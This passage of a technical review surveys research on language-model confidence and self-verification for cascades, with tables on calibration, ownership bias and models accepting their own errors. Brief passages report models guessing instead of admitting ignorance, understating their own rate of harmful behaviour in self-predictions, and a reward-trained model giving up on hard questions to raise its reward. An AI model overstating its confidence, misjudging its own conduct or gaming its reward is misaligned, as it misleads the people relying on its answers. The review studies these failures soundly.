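Fable 5's scores also separated right answers from wrong ones better than GPT-5.6-sol's did. Sánchez gives the number of answers and the accuracy in each of four confidence bands, which is enough for a rough AUROC if answers within a band count as ties. In the buried condition, the AUROC is about 0.70 for Fable 5 and 0.57 for GPT-5.6-sol. In the clean condition, a threshold of 90 would have accepted all 21 of GPT-5.6-sol's wrong answers. It would have accepted 5 of Fable 5's 13 wrong answers and rejected 18 of its 110 correct ones.

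The grading understated both models' accuracy. The software marked an answer correct only if it contained the reference answer or a listed variant, so "$8.4M" failed when the reference was "$8.4 million". An automated second check reversed many of these verdicts. Sánchez reviewed 34 of the reversals without seeing which model had written the answer, and agreed with 30. Across all six models in the buried condition, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of 80 or more, and this share fell to about 50% after provisional regrading. GPT-5.6-sol's true gap is therefore probably smaller than 16 points, but 41 questions are too few to estimate precisely how much smaller.

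### Forecasts made before the attempt

All the scores so far rate a finished answer. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether a model can predict its success at a problem it has not yet tried. In August 2026 they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each one and then worked on them for about three weeks.

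The team left out 13 of the problems. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, and five had faulty or unclear statements. Of the remaining 87, the model solved 9, with computer-checked proofs. Its average forecast was 0.617, but its success rate was 0.103.

| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 (5%) |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 (5%) |
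| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 (18%) |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 (38%) |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The forecasts were very poor as probabilities. The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that would result from forecasting 50% for every problem. They were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher and 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited computing time would have done well to start with the highest-rated problems.

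That AUROC is uncertain because it rests on nine successes. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.52 to 0.91, which is too narrow because five of the nine solutions fell into two groups of linked problems with a common argument.

The model's choice of problems doesn't by itself explain its overconfidence, because a calibrated model would have solved 60% of the problems it rated at 60%, whichever ones it picked. But the choice does limit what Khaitan and colleagues could observe, since they have no forecasts below 50%. Open conjectures are also an unusual set of problems, because several people may have already failed to solve one that looks easy. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction, which only turns the problem into a different one, for a full proof. In a cascade, the model would see the finished attempt when it gave its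 score.

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) measured how much better a model's stated confidence tracks correctness after the model has attempted the question. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated their confidence before solving each question and again after answering it. The test set had 750 trivia questions, 500 maths problems and 400 logic puzzles.

| Model | Task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
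|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Maths | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Maths | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

AUROC was higher after the attempt in five of the six cases, but most of the gains were small compared with their margins of error. The clear exception was Claude on maths, where its confidence predicted correctness no better than guessing before it tried a problem, but fairly well afterwards. On logic puzzles, seeing its own answer made Claude's calibration clearly worse.

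A forecast made from the question alone may also mainly measure how hard the question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of equal size but different training data to predict which trivia questions they could answer. Each model's forecasts were only about six points higher on questions that only it got right than on questions that only the other got right. A cascade's decision to accept an answer depends on whether this model got this question right, and most of the information about that seems to become available only once the model has answered.

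### Agreement between samples

Meyer and colleagues measured how well several scores tracked correctness on their 99 trivia questions, including agreement with three extra answers.

| Score | DeepSeek Flash: AUROC | DeepSeek Flash: ECE | Claude Sonnet 5: AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| Confidence stated in a second call | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.959 | 0.075 |
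| Agreement | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.144 |
| Average of agreement and first row | 0.973 | 0.032 | 0.926 | 0.075 |

Agreement took three extra calls and ranked the answers worst, partly because it has only four possible values. The more serious problem is that a model can repeat a mistake. All three extra answers matched the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. A cascade that accepted only unanimous answers would have had a false acceptance rate of 44% with DeepSeek and 25% with Sonnet. Averaging agreement with the stated confidence seemed to help DeepSeek and hurt Sonnet, but neither change was statistically reliable.

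The score that takes the least computation, a number the model states along with its answer, did about as well as any other. But each model made only eight or nine errors, so the differences among the top scores could easily be due to chance. Using a second call to get the score made DeepSeek underconfident. Its scores averaged 0.776 although 91% of its answers were right, but its AUROC stayed high at 0.920. A lower acceptance threshold would compensate for most of the underconfidence.

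### When the answer key is wrong

Meyer and colleagues graded the trivia answers by matching them against the benchmark's reference answers, then checked by hand every answer marked wrong. Four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. In one case, the reference answer was that the tennis player Jimmy Connors won ten Grand Slam titles, but the model had correctly said eight.

Errors like these make a model look overconfident. If the key wrongly marks 4 of every 100 answers as incorrect, measured accuracy drops by 4 points and a perfectly calibrated model appears 4 points too confident. DeepSeek's entire calibration error after the corrections was smaller than that, at 0.029. The errors also lower AUROC, because a correct answer with a high score now counts as a wrong answer with a high score. An engineer who picked a threshold using such data would tend to set it too high. The hand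 check was also biased, because it could only change answers from wrong to right and would have missed any wrong answer that the key had marked correct.

Using a language model as the grader doesn't remove the problem. In a smaller test, DeepSeek wrote 100 claims about the lives of 20 people, and Sonnet 5 compared them with Wikipedia. Sonnet marked 20 of them as contradicted. After reading those 20 claims, Meyer and colleagues changed 15 of the labels.

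Differences in grading may partly explain why results on the same benchmark disagree. Kale also used TriviaQA questions, graded the answers by automatic matching, and found an AUROC of 0.606 for GPT-5.4's confidence in its finished answers. Sonnet 5 reached 0.959 with a similar second call in the hand-checked test. The models and prompts also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from grading.

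### Differences by task, model size, prompt and method

How well calibrated each model is depends on the task. GPT-5.6-sol was overconfident on the document questions, but not on an easier quiz that Sánchez also gave it, which involved reading values off images of charts and tables. Its confidence on that quiz averaged 97.9%, and it was right 97.1% of the time. On the document questions its confidence was also about 98%, but its accuracy was about 15 points lower. Fable 5, the better calibrated of the two on documents, was underconfident on the charts, averaging 89.3% confidence with the same 97.1% accuracy.

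Small models show the pattern in a more extreme form. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters how confident they were in their answers to MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam with ten options per question. They compared this with the probability each model had given to the letter of its answer:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE of token probability | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
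| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |

The five models answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly but stated an average confidence above 80%. Token probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence for all five. This advantage on hard questions doesn't hold generally, because on four easier benchmarks the difference between the two methods was small or went in either direction. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) also reports widespread overconfidence when models filled gaps in equational proofs.

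The reliability of a model's confidence depends less on a question's language than on the knowledge needed to answer it. When Kale translated the trivia, maths and logic questions into Marathi, an Indian language, confidence was about as reliable as it had been in English. It was much less reliable on 201 questions that native speakers had written about local events, using Marathi news reports.

Size helps most clearly within one family of models. In Phalod's test, the AUROC of self-verification on ARC-Challenge rose from 0.765 for Qwen-1.5B to 0.886 for Qwen-7B, while that of the average log-probability didn't change. Across families, a larger model isn't always better at judging its answers. Phalod's DeepSeek model was slightly larger than Qwen-7B but far worse at this, and in the MMLU-Pro results the stated confidence of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral had a higher calibration error than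 that of the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

The effect of wording also depends on the model and the task. Phalod tried a second prompt that differed only in its opening sentence, which presented the job as an audit. On ARC-Challenge, this changed AUROC by at most 0.026. On TruthfulQA, it raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620, so self-verification went from worse than the average log-probability to slightly better.

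Rewording the prompt can even leave replies without a usable score. After one paraphrase of the task instructions, Karmakar and Chatterjee could extract a confidence from only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies on a sentiment test, although most other wordings worked. A cascade needs a rule for replies without a score. If it escalates all of them, a seemingly harmless edit to the prompt could send nearly all its traffic to the expensive model.

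The formula behind a calibration figure can matter as much as the model. Karmakar and Chatterjee rescaled the token probabilities of the valid answer letters so that they added up to 1. Rescaling changed ECE by 0.149 on average, which is more than the token-level ECE of Llama-3.2-3B or Mistral-7B in the table above.

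## Why do models accept their own wrong answers?

Evidence supports three explanations for why models give their own wrong answers high scores. Post-training makes models overconfident in general. The chat format raises a model's confidence in any text presented as its own reply. And a model that checks its answer often repeats the mistake it made while answering.

### Training after pretraining

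In pretraining, a model predicts the next token of a text, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose one of two possible tokens follows 60% of the time. A model that gives it a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67, and one that gives it 0.9 has an average loss of 0.98, so training pushes the 0.9 back towards 0.6. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a general form of this argument to explain why pretrained models tend to be well calibrated.

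Instruction tuning, which turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, often ends with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good replies. If one answer is right 60% of the time and the other 40%, the model gets the most reward on average by always giving the first. Its probability for that answer then moves towards 1, although the answer is still right only 60% of the time.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, before and after instruction tuning. They tested the tuned models with and without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. The table gives the ECE of the probabilities for all four answer letters.

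| Model | Pretrained | Tuned, no chat template | Tuned, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Tuning raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131 on average, and the chat template added another 0.027. Tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 points, so going back to the pretrained model would improve calibration but make the answers less accurate. The tuned models were also worse calibrated when asked to judge an answer. The average ECE of P(True), the probability a model assigns to an answer being true, was 0.096 for the pretrained models and 0.288 for the tuned ones in chat format.

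These figures explain why an answer scored 0.95 may be much less than 95% likely to be right. They don't show that tuning makes wrong answers score higher than right ones. If tuning mostly pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, as it seemed to in the chatbots that Kadavath and colleagues tested, adjusting the acceptance threshold can compensate.

Kalai and colleagues also blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were graded this way. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's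 o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by declining to answer.

Their remedy is to announce a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" costs nothing, answering pays when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. This amounts to writing an acceptance threshold into the prompt, and a cascade could escalate whenever the model replies "I don't know". But the model has to apply the threshold correctly. In the journal version's test on SimpleQA, four frontier models declined more often as the penalty rose, yet all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9. Fewer than 75% and 90% of the answers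 they gave were therefore right.

The grading argument explains why a model answers when it is unsure, but it explains less well why the model then rates that answer highly. A model that guesses and states a confidence of 30% loses no points on a test that counts only right answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't settle this either, because they compared models before and after tuning without varying the grading method.

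### Answers in the assistant's turn

Because the chat template caused a small extra harm, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether models assign higher confidence to an answer when it appears as their own. They showed each model a question with the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The table shows how many points higher the confidence was when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

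| Way of asking | Average of six open models | Range across the six | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 7.0 to 31.2 | 7.6 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 1.5 to 35.4 | 11.2 |
| Phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 2.5 to 46.1 | 22.2 |

The team calls this ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers.

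The models hadn't chosen these answers. The team inserted each of the four options separately, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. The confidences for a question's four options should add up to 100%, but on average they totaled between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn, depending on how the team asked, and between 135% and 243% in the user's turn. A model is therefore more confident in an answer merely because it appears in the model's own turn, even if the model would never have given it. The experiment can't show how large the effect is for answers a model chose itself. In tests with open answers instead of listed options, the average gap was somewhat smaller, between 7.5 and 19.6 points. Wording may also contribute, because the request for a percentage mentioned "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

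The remedy is to show the model its answer as if the user had written it. On MMLU this lowered ECE by 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for phrases, without any retraining. These results make the remedy look better than it is, though, because three quarters of the answers were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would also have improved calibration. A cheap model that is right 80% of the time with an average P(True) of 0.85 is overconfident by 5 points. A drop of 16 points would lower its average to 0.69 and make it underconfident by 11 points.

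Moving answers from the assistant's turn to the user's turn improves a cascade with a tuned threshold only if wrong answers lose more confidence than right ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no clear difference in general, but some wrong answers scored as high as 0.6 in the assistant's turn and close to 0 in the user's. Moving those answers would help at a threshold of 0.5. An engineer who makes this change needs a new threshold either way.

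*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a related bias in models' predictions of their own behaviour. On six tests of harmful behaviour, models predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent. Their predictions for the generic agent matched their own actual behaviour at least as well as their predictions for themselves did.

Ownership also affects whether a model corrects an error. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same mistake either into the model's unfinished reply or into the user's message, and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. In the simplest case, the inserted text stated that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

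blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply ÷ success rate with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it corrects an error when the error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. A model that corrects 80% of the errors in the user's messages but only 28% of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models that answer without reasoning first. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were often able to fix the mistake but didn't start to do so on their own.

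Tsui attributes this blind spot to the examples used in tuning. In typical datasets, the median example contains none of the words, such as "wait" or "however", that often introduce a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so a cheap model that reasons before it answers may be less affected.

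Tests with inserted errors overstate how much a cascade would gain from moving a model's answer into the user's turn. When Tsui presented models' own errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest.

### Making the same mistake twice

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied self-verification without the cue of the assistant's turn. Six open vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then saw the image, the question and its answer in a new conversation, with the answer in the user's message, and judged whether the answer was correct.

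The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers on average, ranging from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. They also accepted about 81% of their correct answers, so a verdict of "correct" was weak evidence that an answer was right. In a related test, the models answered 41% of questions correctly before any checking. At that accuracy and these acceptance rates, only about 45% of the accepted answers would be correct.

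A lenient judge would accept many wrong answers regardless of which model wrote them. To separate leniency from a preference for a model's own errors, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge the same 20,394 wrong answers, without saying which model had written each one. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that every model was still more likely to accept its own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a judge accepts 60% of other models' errors, these ratios correspond to accepting 78% and 93% of its own.

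Much of this is a general preference for the model's own answers. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own correct answers 10.5 points more often than other models' correct answers. The 7.1-point difference between these gaps was statistically reliable on average, but it came mostly from three models, including Gemma-4-E4B, where it was 26 points.

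The models couldn't tell from the conversation which answers were theirs, so the preference must come from the answers themselves. Jin and colleagues mention shared blind spots and writing style as possible causes. Another of their experiments, in which models answered questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, supports the blind-spot explanation. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it, and only about 8% of new answers were right. Checking an answer by solving the question again and comparing the two results worked worse than asking the model for a verdict, since it accepted about 90% of wrong answers.

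Ignoring the image doesn't explain the models' false acceptances either. When the researchers replaced each image with a similar one, the models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the correct ones. Some verdicts therefore depended on the image, but this was only slightly more common for false acceptances than for correct ones.

### When is checking easier than solving?

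Self-verification seems promising because many answers are easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a long search, but checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. The check also uses different steps from the search, so a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in the other.

A question about an image often has no such shortcut. If the question is how many nodules a scan shows and the proposed answer is two, the model has to count them again. If it missed a faint one the first time, it will probably miss it again, and the second count will seem to confirm the answer. Recalled facts can have the same problem, since a model that misremembers a birthday can check the date only against the same memory.

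Kalai and colleagues prove that producing valid statements is harder than recognizing them, in the sense that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements as valid or invalid. This result may not apply to a model judging its own answers in a cascade, because the invalid statements in the classification test are random errors, while the wrong answers in a cascade are ones the model itself produced, usually because it found them likely.

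In the birthday example, the classifier in the proof uses the model's own probabilities and accepts any date to which the model gives more than a 1 in 364 chance. It would reject most random wrong dates if the model gave them little probability, but it would accept a wrong date that the model strongly favoured. A useful check therefore has to use something the first attempt didn't, such as working the calculation backwards or looking more closely at one detail.

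### MirageCheck

Jin and colleagues designed MirageCheck to supply such a detail with the same model and no outside information. It rechecks only the answers that the model has already accepted. The model first answers the question again without seeing its original answer, which produces a rival answer. Three steps follow, each in a new conversation:

1. **Contrast.** The model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question about what would distinguish them. If the answers are "two nodules" and "three nodules", it might ask how many separate round spots are visible.
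2. **Measure.** The model sees the image and the new question but neither answer, and records what it observes.
3. **Bind.** The model sees the recorded observation and both answers in random order, without the image, and picks the answer that the observation supports. The system keeps the original answer only if the model picks it.

The rival answer only determines what to look for and doesn't count as a vote, since it may be wrong too. Hiding both answers in the second step keeps them from influencing the observation. When the model could see them in that step, false acceptance rose by 3.0 points.

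The table compares MirageCheck with a plain request for a verdict and with self-grounded verification, in which the model describes the relevant findings before it sees the answer. The figures are averages over the six models. The false rejection rates are calculated from the reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected.

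| Method | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 71.0% | 18.6% | 55.2% |
| Self-grounded verification | 59.4% | 26.1% | 57.3% |
| MirageCheck | 44.8% | 35.5% | 59.8% |

MirageCheck cut false acceptance by 14.6 points compared with self-grounded verification. The paper's results by dataset imply a cut of 19.4 points, from 58.9% to 39.5%, though the two averages should agree. Either way, the method still accepts at least about 40% of wrong answers, and it rejects almost twice as many correct answers as a plain verdict does. Balanced accuracy rose by less than 5 points over the plain verdict because a rise in false rejection offset most of the drop in false acceptance.

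Some of MirageCheck's gain does come from telling right answers from wrong ones, though. On one dataset, Jin and colleagues randomly rejected as many accepted answers as MirageCheck had, and balanced accuracy fell from 56.4% to 55.3%. MirageCheck raised it to 64.2%. Taking the majority of nine plain verdicts didn't help either. On the answers for which all the methods compared gave a verdict, the majority vote accepted 76% of the wrong ones, compared with 56% for MirageCheck.

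MirageCheck's price is a serious obstacle to using it in a cascade, because it made an average of 9.17 model calls per question. In Burleigh's test, nine extra Haiku calls would cost more than one Opus call. Nine gpt-6-luna calls, however, would cost 9% of one equally long gpt-6-astra call, which could be worth paying if errors have serious consequences.

### From medical images to other cascades

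The 71.0% figure is a poor estimate for most text cascades. The six models have roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters and were instructed to give the verdict before the explanation, so they could not reason before deciding. The study also counted only the verdicts. A cascade with a graded score could raise its threshold and reject some of the answers that these models called correct.

In one comparison, five models accepted 22 to 34 percentage points more of their wrong answers on questions about medical images than on questions about ordinary photographs. Medical training didn't solve the problem. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and MedGemma were built for medicine, yet they had two of the three highest false acceptance rates.

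The models also struggled to use the evidence they had. In one experiment, they judged proposed answers about whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. Five models were also given the exact coordinate needed to answer, yet only 60% of their usable verdicts were right. A stronger model should have little trouble using that coordinate, so the high acceptance rate partly reflects weak reasoning as well as repeated misreading of the image.

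The tendency to repeat an error is more likely to carry over to other models than the exact rate, since DeepSeek Flash, a far larger model, also repeated some of its errors in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues. In the medical study, a different model was less likely to accept a given error, but separate models can share mistakes. Jin and colleagues tested MirageCheck only on questions that the image can answer, and its middle step works only for such questions. A text model that recalls a fact from memory has no image to look at again, so it would need a document or a tool instead.

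## Can training or a second model make the score more reliable?

Some ways to make the score more reliable leave the model unchanged, such as presenting the answer as the user's or rescaling the scores by isotonic regression. An engineer can also train the model to judge its own answers or have a different model check them. Both of these cost money, which a cascade recovers only by escalating less often or accepting fewer errors.

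### A reward that makes honesty the best policy

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the confidence a model states has no effect on its reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence, which is the Brier score of a single answer. If s is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

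reward = y − (s − y)²

Suppose the answer has a chance p of being right. The squared error is (1 − s)² with probability p and s² with probability 1 − p, so on average it is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can't change the second term by stating a different confidence. The first term is zero when s = p and positive otherwise, so the expected error is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true chance. Subtracting this error from the average value of y, which is p, gives

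expected reward = p² − (s − p)²

An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model's stated confidence is 60%, and 0.24 if it is 95%. An answer with a 30% chance earns at most 0.09 on average. The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its actual estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

If an answer has probability p of being correct but gets a score of s, the misjudgment adds a cost of L × |p − threshold| in a cascade only if the threshold lies between p and s. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the added cost is L(s − p)²/2, which is proportional to the squared error. The reward therefore gives every threshold equal weight, although a cascade will use only one.

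Rewarding calibration alone can favor an answer that is certain to be wrong over one that is probably right. Without the y term, the best expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 for the 60% answer but 0 for a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model this way in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

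Doubling the weight of the squared error changes the best expected reward to p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half, so the model gets a higher reward by giving up on hard questions. On questions about a set of paragraphs, some of which lacked the necessary facts, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. The model sometimes replied only "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. At the original weight of 1, accuracy stayed close to accuracy with the ordinary reward.

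*ConfTuner* (2025) uses a version of the Brier score as the loss in ordinary fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. The loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence value nearest to the true chance that its answer is correct.

### Does the training work on new tasks?

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked facts it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs included and on six other tasks, including trivia, maths and science. The table compares four scores. The classifier in the table is a second 7-billion-parameter model that they trained to predict whether the first model's answer was right.

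| Score | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | New tasks: AUROC | New tasks: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ordinary reward | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence, Brier reward | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Average token probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

Training with the Brier reward lowered accuracy by about one point on HotpotQA and did not lower it on the new tasks. It nearly removed the calibration error on HotpotQA, but the average error on the new tasks was still 0.21, too large to take a threshold directly from the cost rule. On HotpotQA, the ordinary model's token probabilities had a slightly higher AUROC (0.72) without special training, so an engineer with a calibration set for that task would have gained nothing in ranking from the Brier reward. On the new tasks, the trained confidence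 ranked answers clearly better than token probability did.

Training on maths problems with the same reward transferred less well, giving an AUROC of 0.60 on new tasks. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated the maths training on three models and tested them on six tasks outside maths. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE fell from 0.50 to 0.20, but AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.54. The model had mostly learned to state lower confidence on unfamiliar tasks, which improves calibration but does little to show which answers to escalate. Qwen3-8B's AUROC rose more, from 0.55 to 0.66. The training can also make answers less accurate. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 59.5% of the maths problems right after ordinary training and 52.1% after training with the Brier reward.

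Lee and Lee's own method also requires the model to state its confidence in its reasoning, and penalizes high confidence there when the answer is wrong. The method recovered much of the lost accuracy and further lowered ECE on new tasks, to between 0.16 and 0.19. AUROC on those tasks barely changed, staying at 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B and rising to 0.69 for Qwen3-8B.

### Confidence tokens

Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, designed their training, called Self-REF, for cascades. It has three steps:

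1. The small model answers the training questions. The system appends a special "confident" token to each right answer and an "unconfident" token to each wrong one.
2. The small model trains on these examples. It learns to predict the token after a wrong answer, but the training ignores the wrong answer's own words so that the model doesn't learn to repeat them.
3. In use, the score is the probability of the "confident" token divided by the combined probability of both tokens.

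The score comes from one extra token, so it adds almost no computation to each answer. The engineer must be able to train the small model and read its probabilities, but the strong model can be closed.

The team paired Llama3-8B with Llama3-70B and measured how many queries the cascade had to escalate to match the large model's accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it had to escalate 39% with Self-REF and 90% with the token probabilities of a small model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. That comparison matters because fine-tuning also teaches the small model some of the subject. On three other datasets, the cascade had to escalate 40% to 65% of queries with Self-REF and 70% to 80% with the same baseline.

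When the small Llama model was trained on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, and then tested on MMLU, the cascade escalated about 70% of queries, up from 39%. Chuang and colleagues call this a slight degradation, which is fair for their other small model, Mistral-7B, where the rate rose from 70% to 75%, but the increase for Llama is large. If cost is proportional to the number of parameters, the small Llama model costs 11% as much as the large one. The cascade then saves about half the large model's cost at 39% escalation and about a fifth at 70%.

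### Learning only to judge

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for judging their own solutions correctly. Each model solved maths problems, a program compared the results with the reference answers, and the model then classified each solution as right or wrong. The training batches held equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model couldn't earn a high reward by approving every solution.

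The team also had the model judge solutions by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, to see whether the skill extended beyond its own work. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

| Judge | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

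Learning to judge helped the smallest model much more than learning to solve, which barely helped at all. At 7 billion parameters, the two kinds of training had nearly equal effects, so the advantage of learning to judge may not carry over to the larger models in today's cascades.

Training to judge also taught the models to solve problems. The 7B model trained to judge averaged 38.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 38.9% for the one trained to solve, and used about a quarter as many tokens. A cascade would save those tokens on every query, including those it escalates.

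The tests were all in mathematics and measured the accuracy of yes-or-no verdicts, which doesn't show how well a graded score would rank answers. The training also discarded every problem the model got wrong on all its attempts, so the model was never trained to reject its answers to the problems a cascade most needs to escalate.

### The Gemma experiment

Ten samples of an answer can provide more information than one stated confidence score, but they take ten times as much compute. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state in one pass the confidence that ten samples would indicate. Cacioli registered the method and stopping rule before collecting the results.

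Gemma answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. It was then trained to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Under the registered plan, training used only questions where its most common answer was correct, so that it wouldn't learn wrong answers. After training, AUROC had fallen from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, so the registered rule was to stop.

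The filter had removed nearly all the examples with low confidence, so the model learned to give 95% confidence every time. After seeing this failure, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled confidences stayed at 0.501. The model had learned to give one of two values nearly every time. It gave 95% for half the questions and was right on 77% of them, and gave 5% for nearly all the rest and was right on 22%.

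A cascade that accepted only the answers scored 95% would escalate half its queries and still accept about 23% of the wrong answers. Accuracy also remained 7.5 points lower than before training, so there are more errors to catch. The uncertainty of the original model's first token, which requires no extra computation, already had an AUROC of 0.701.

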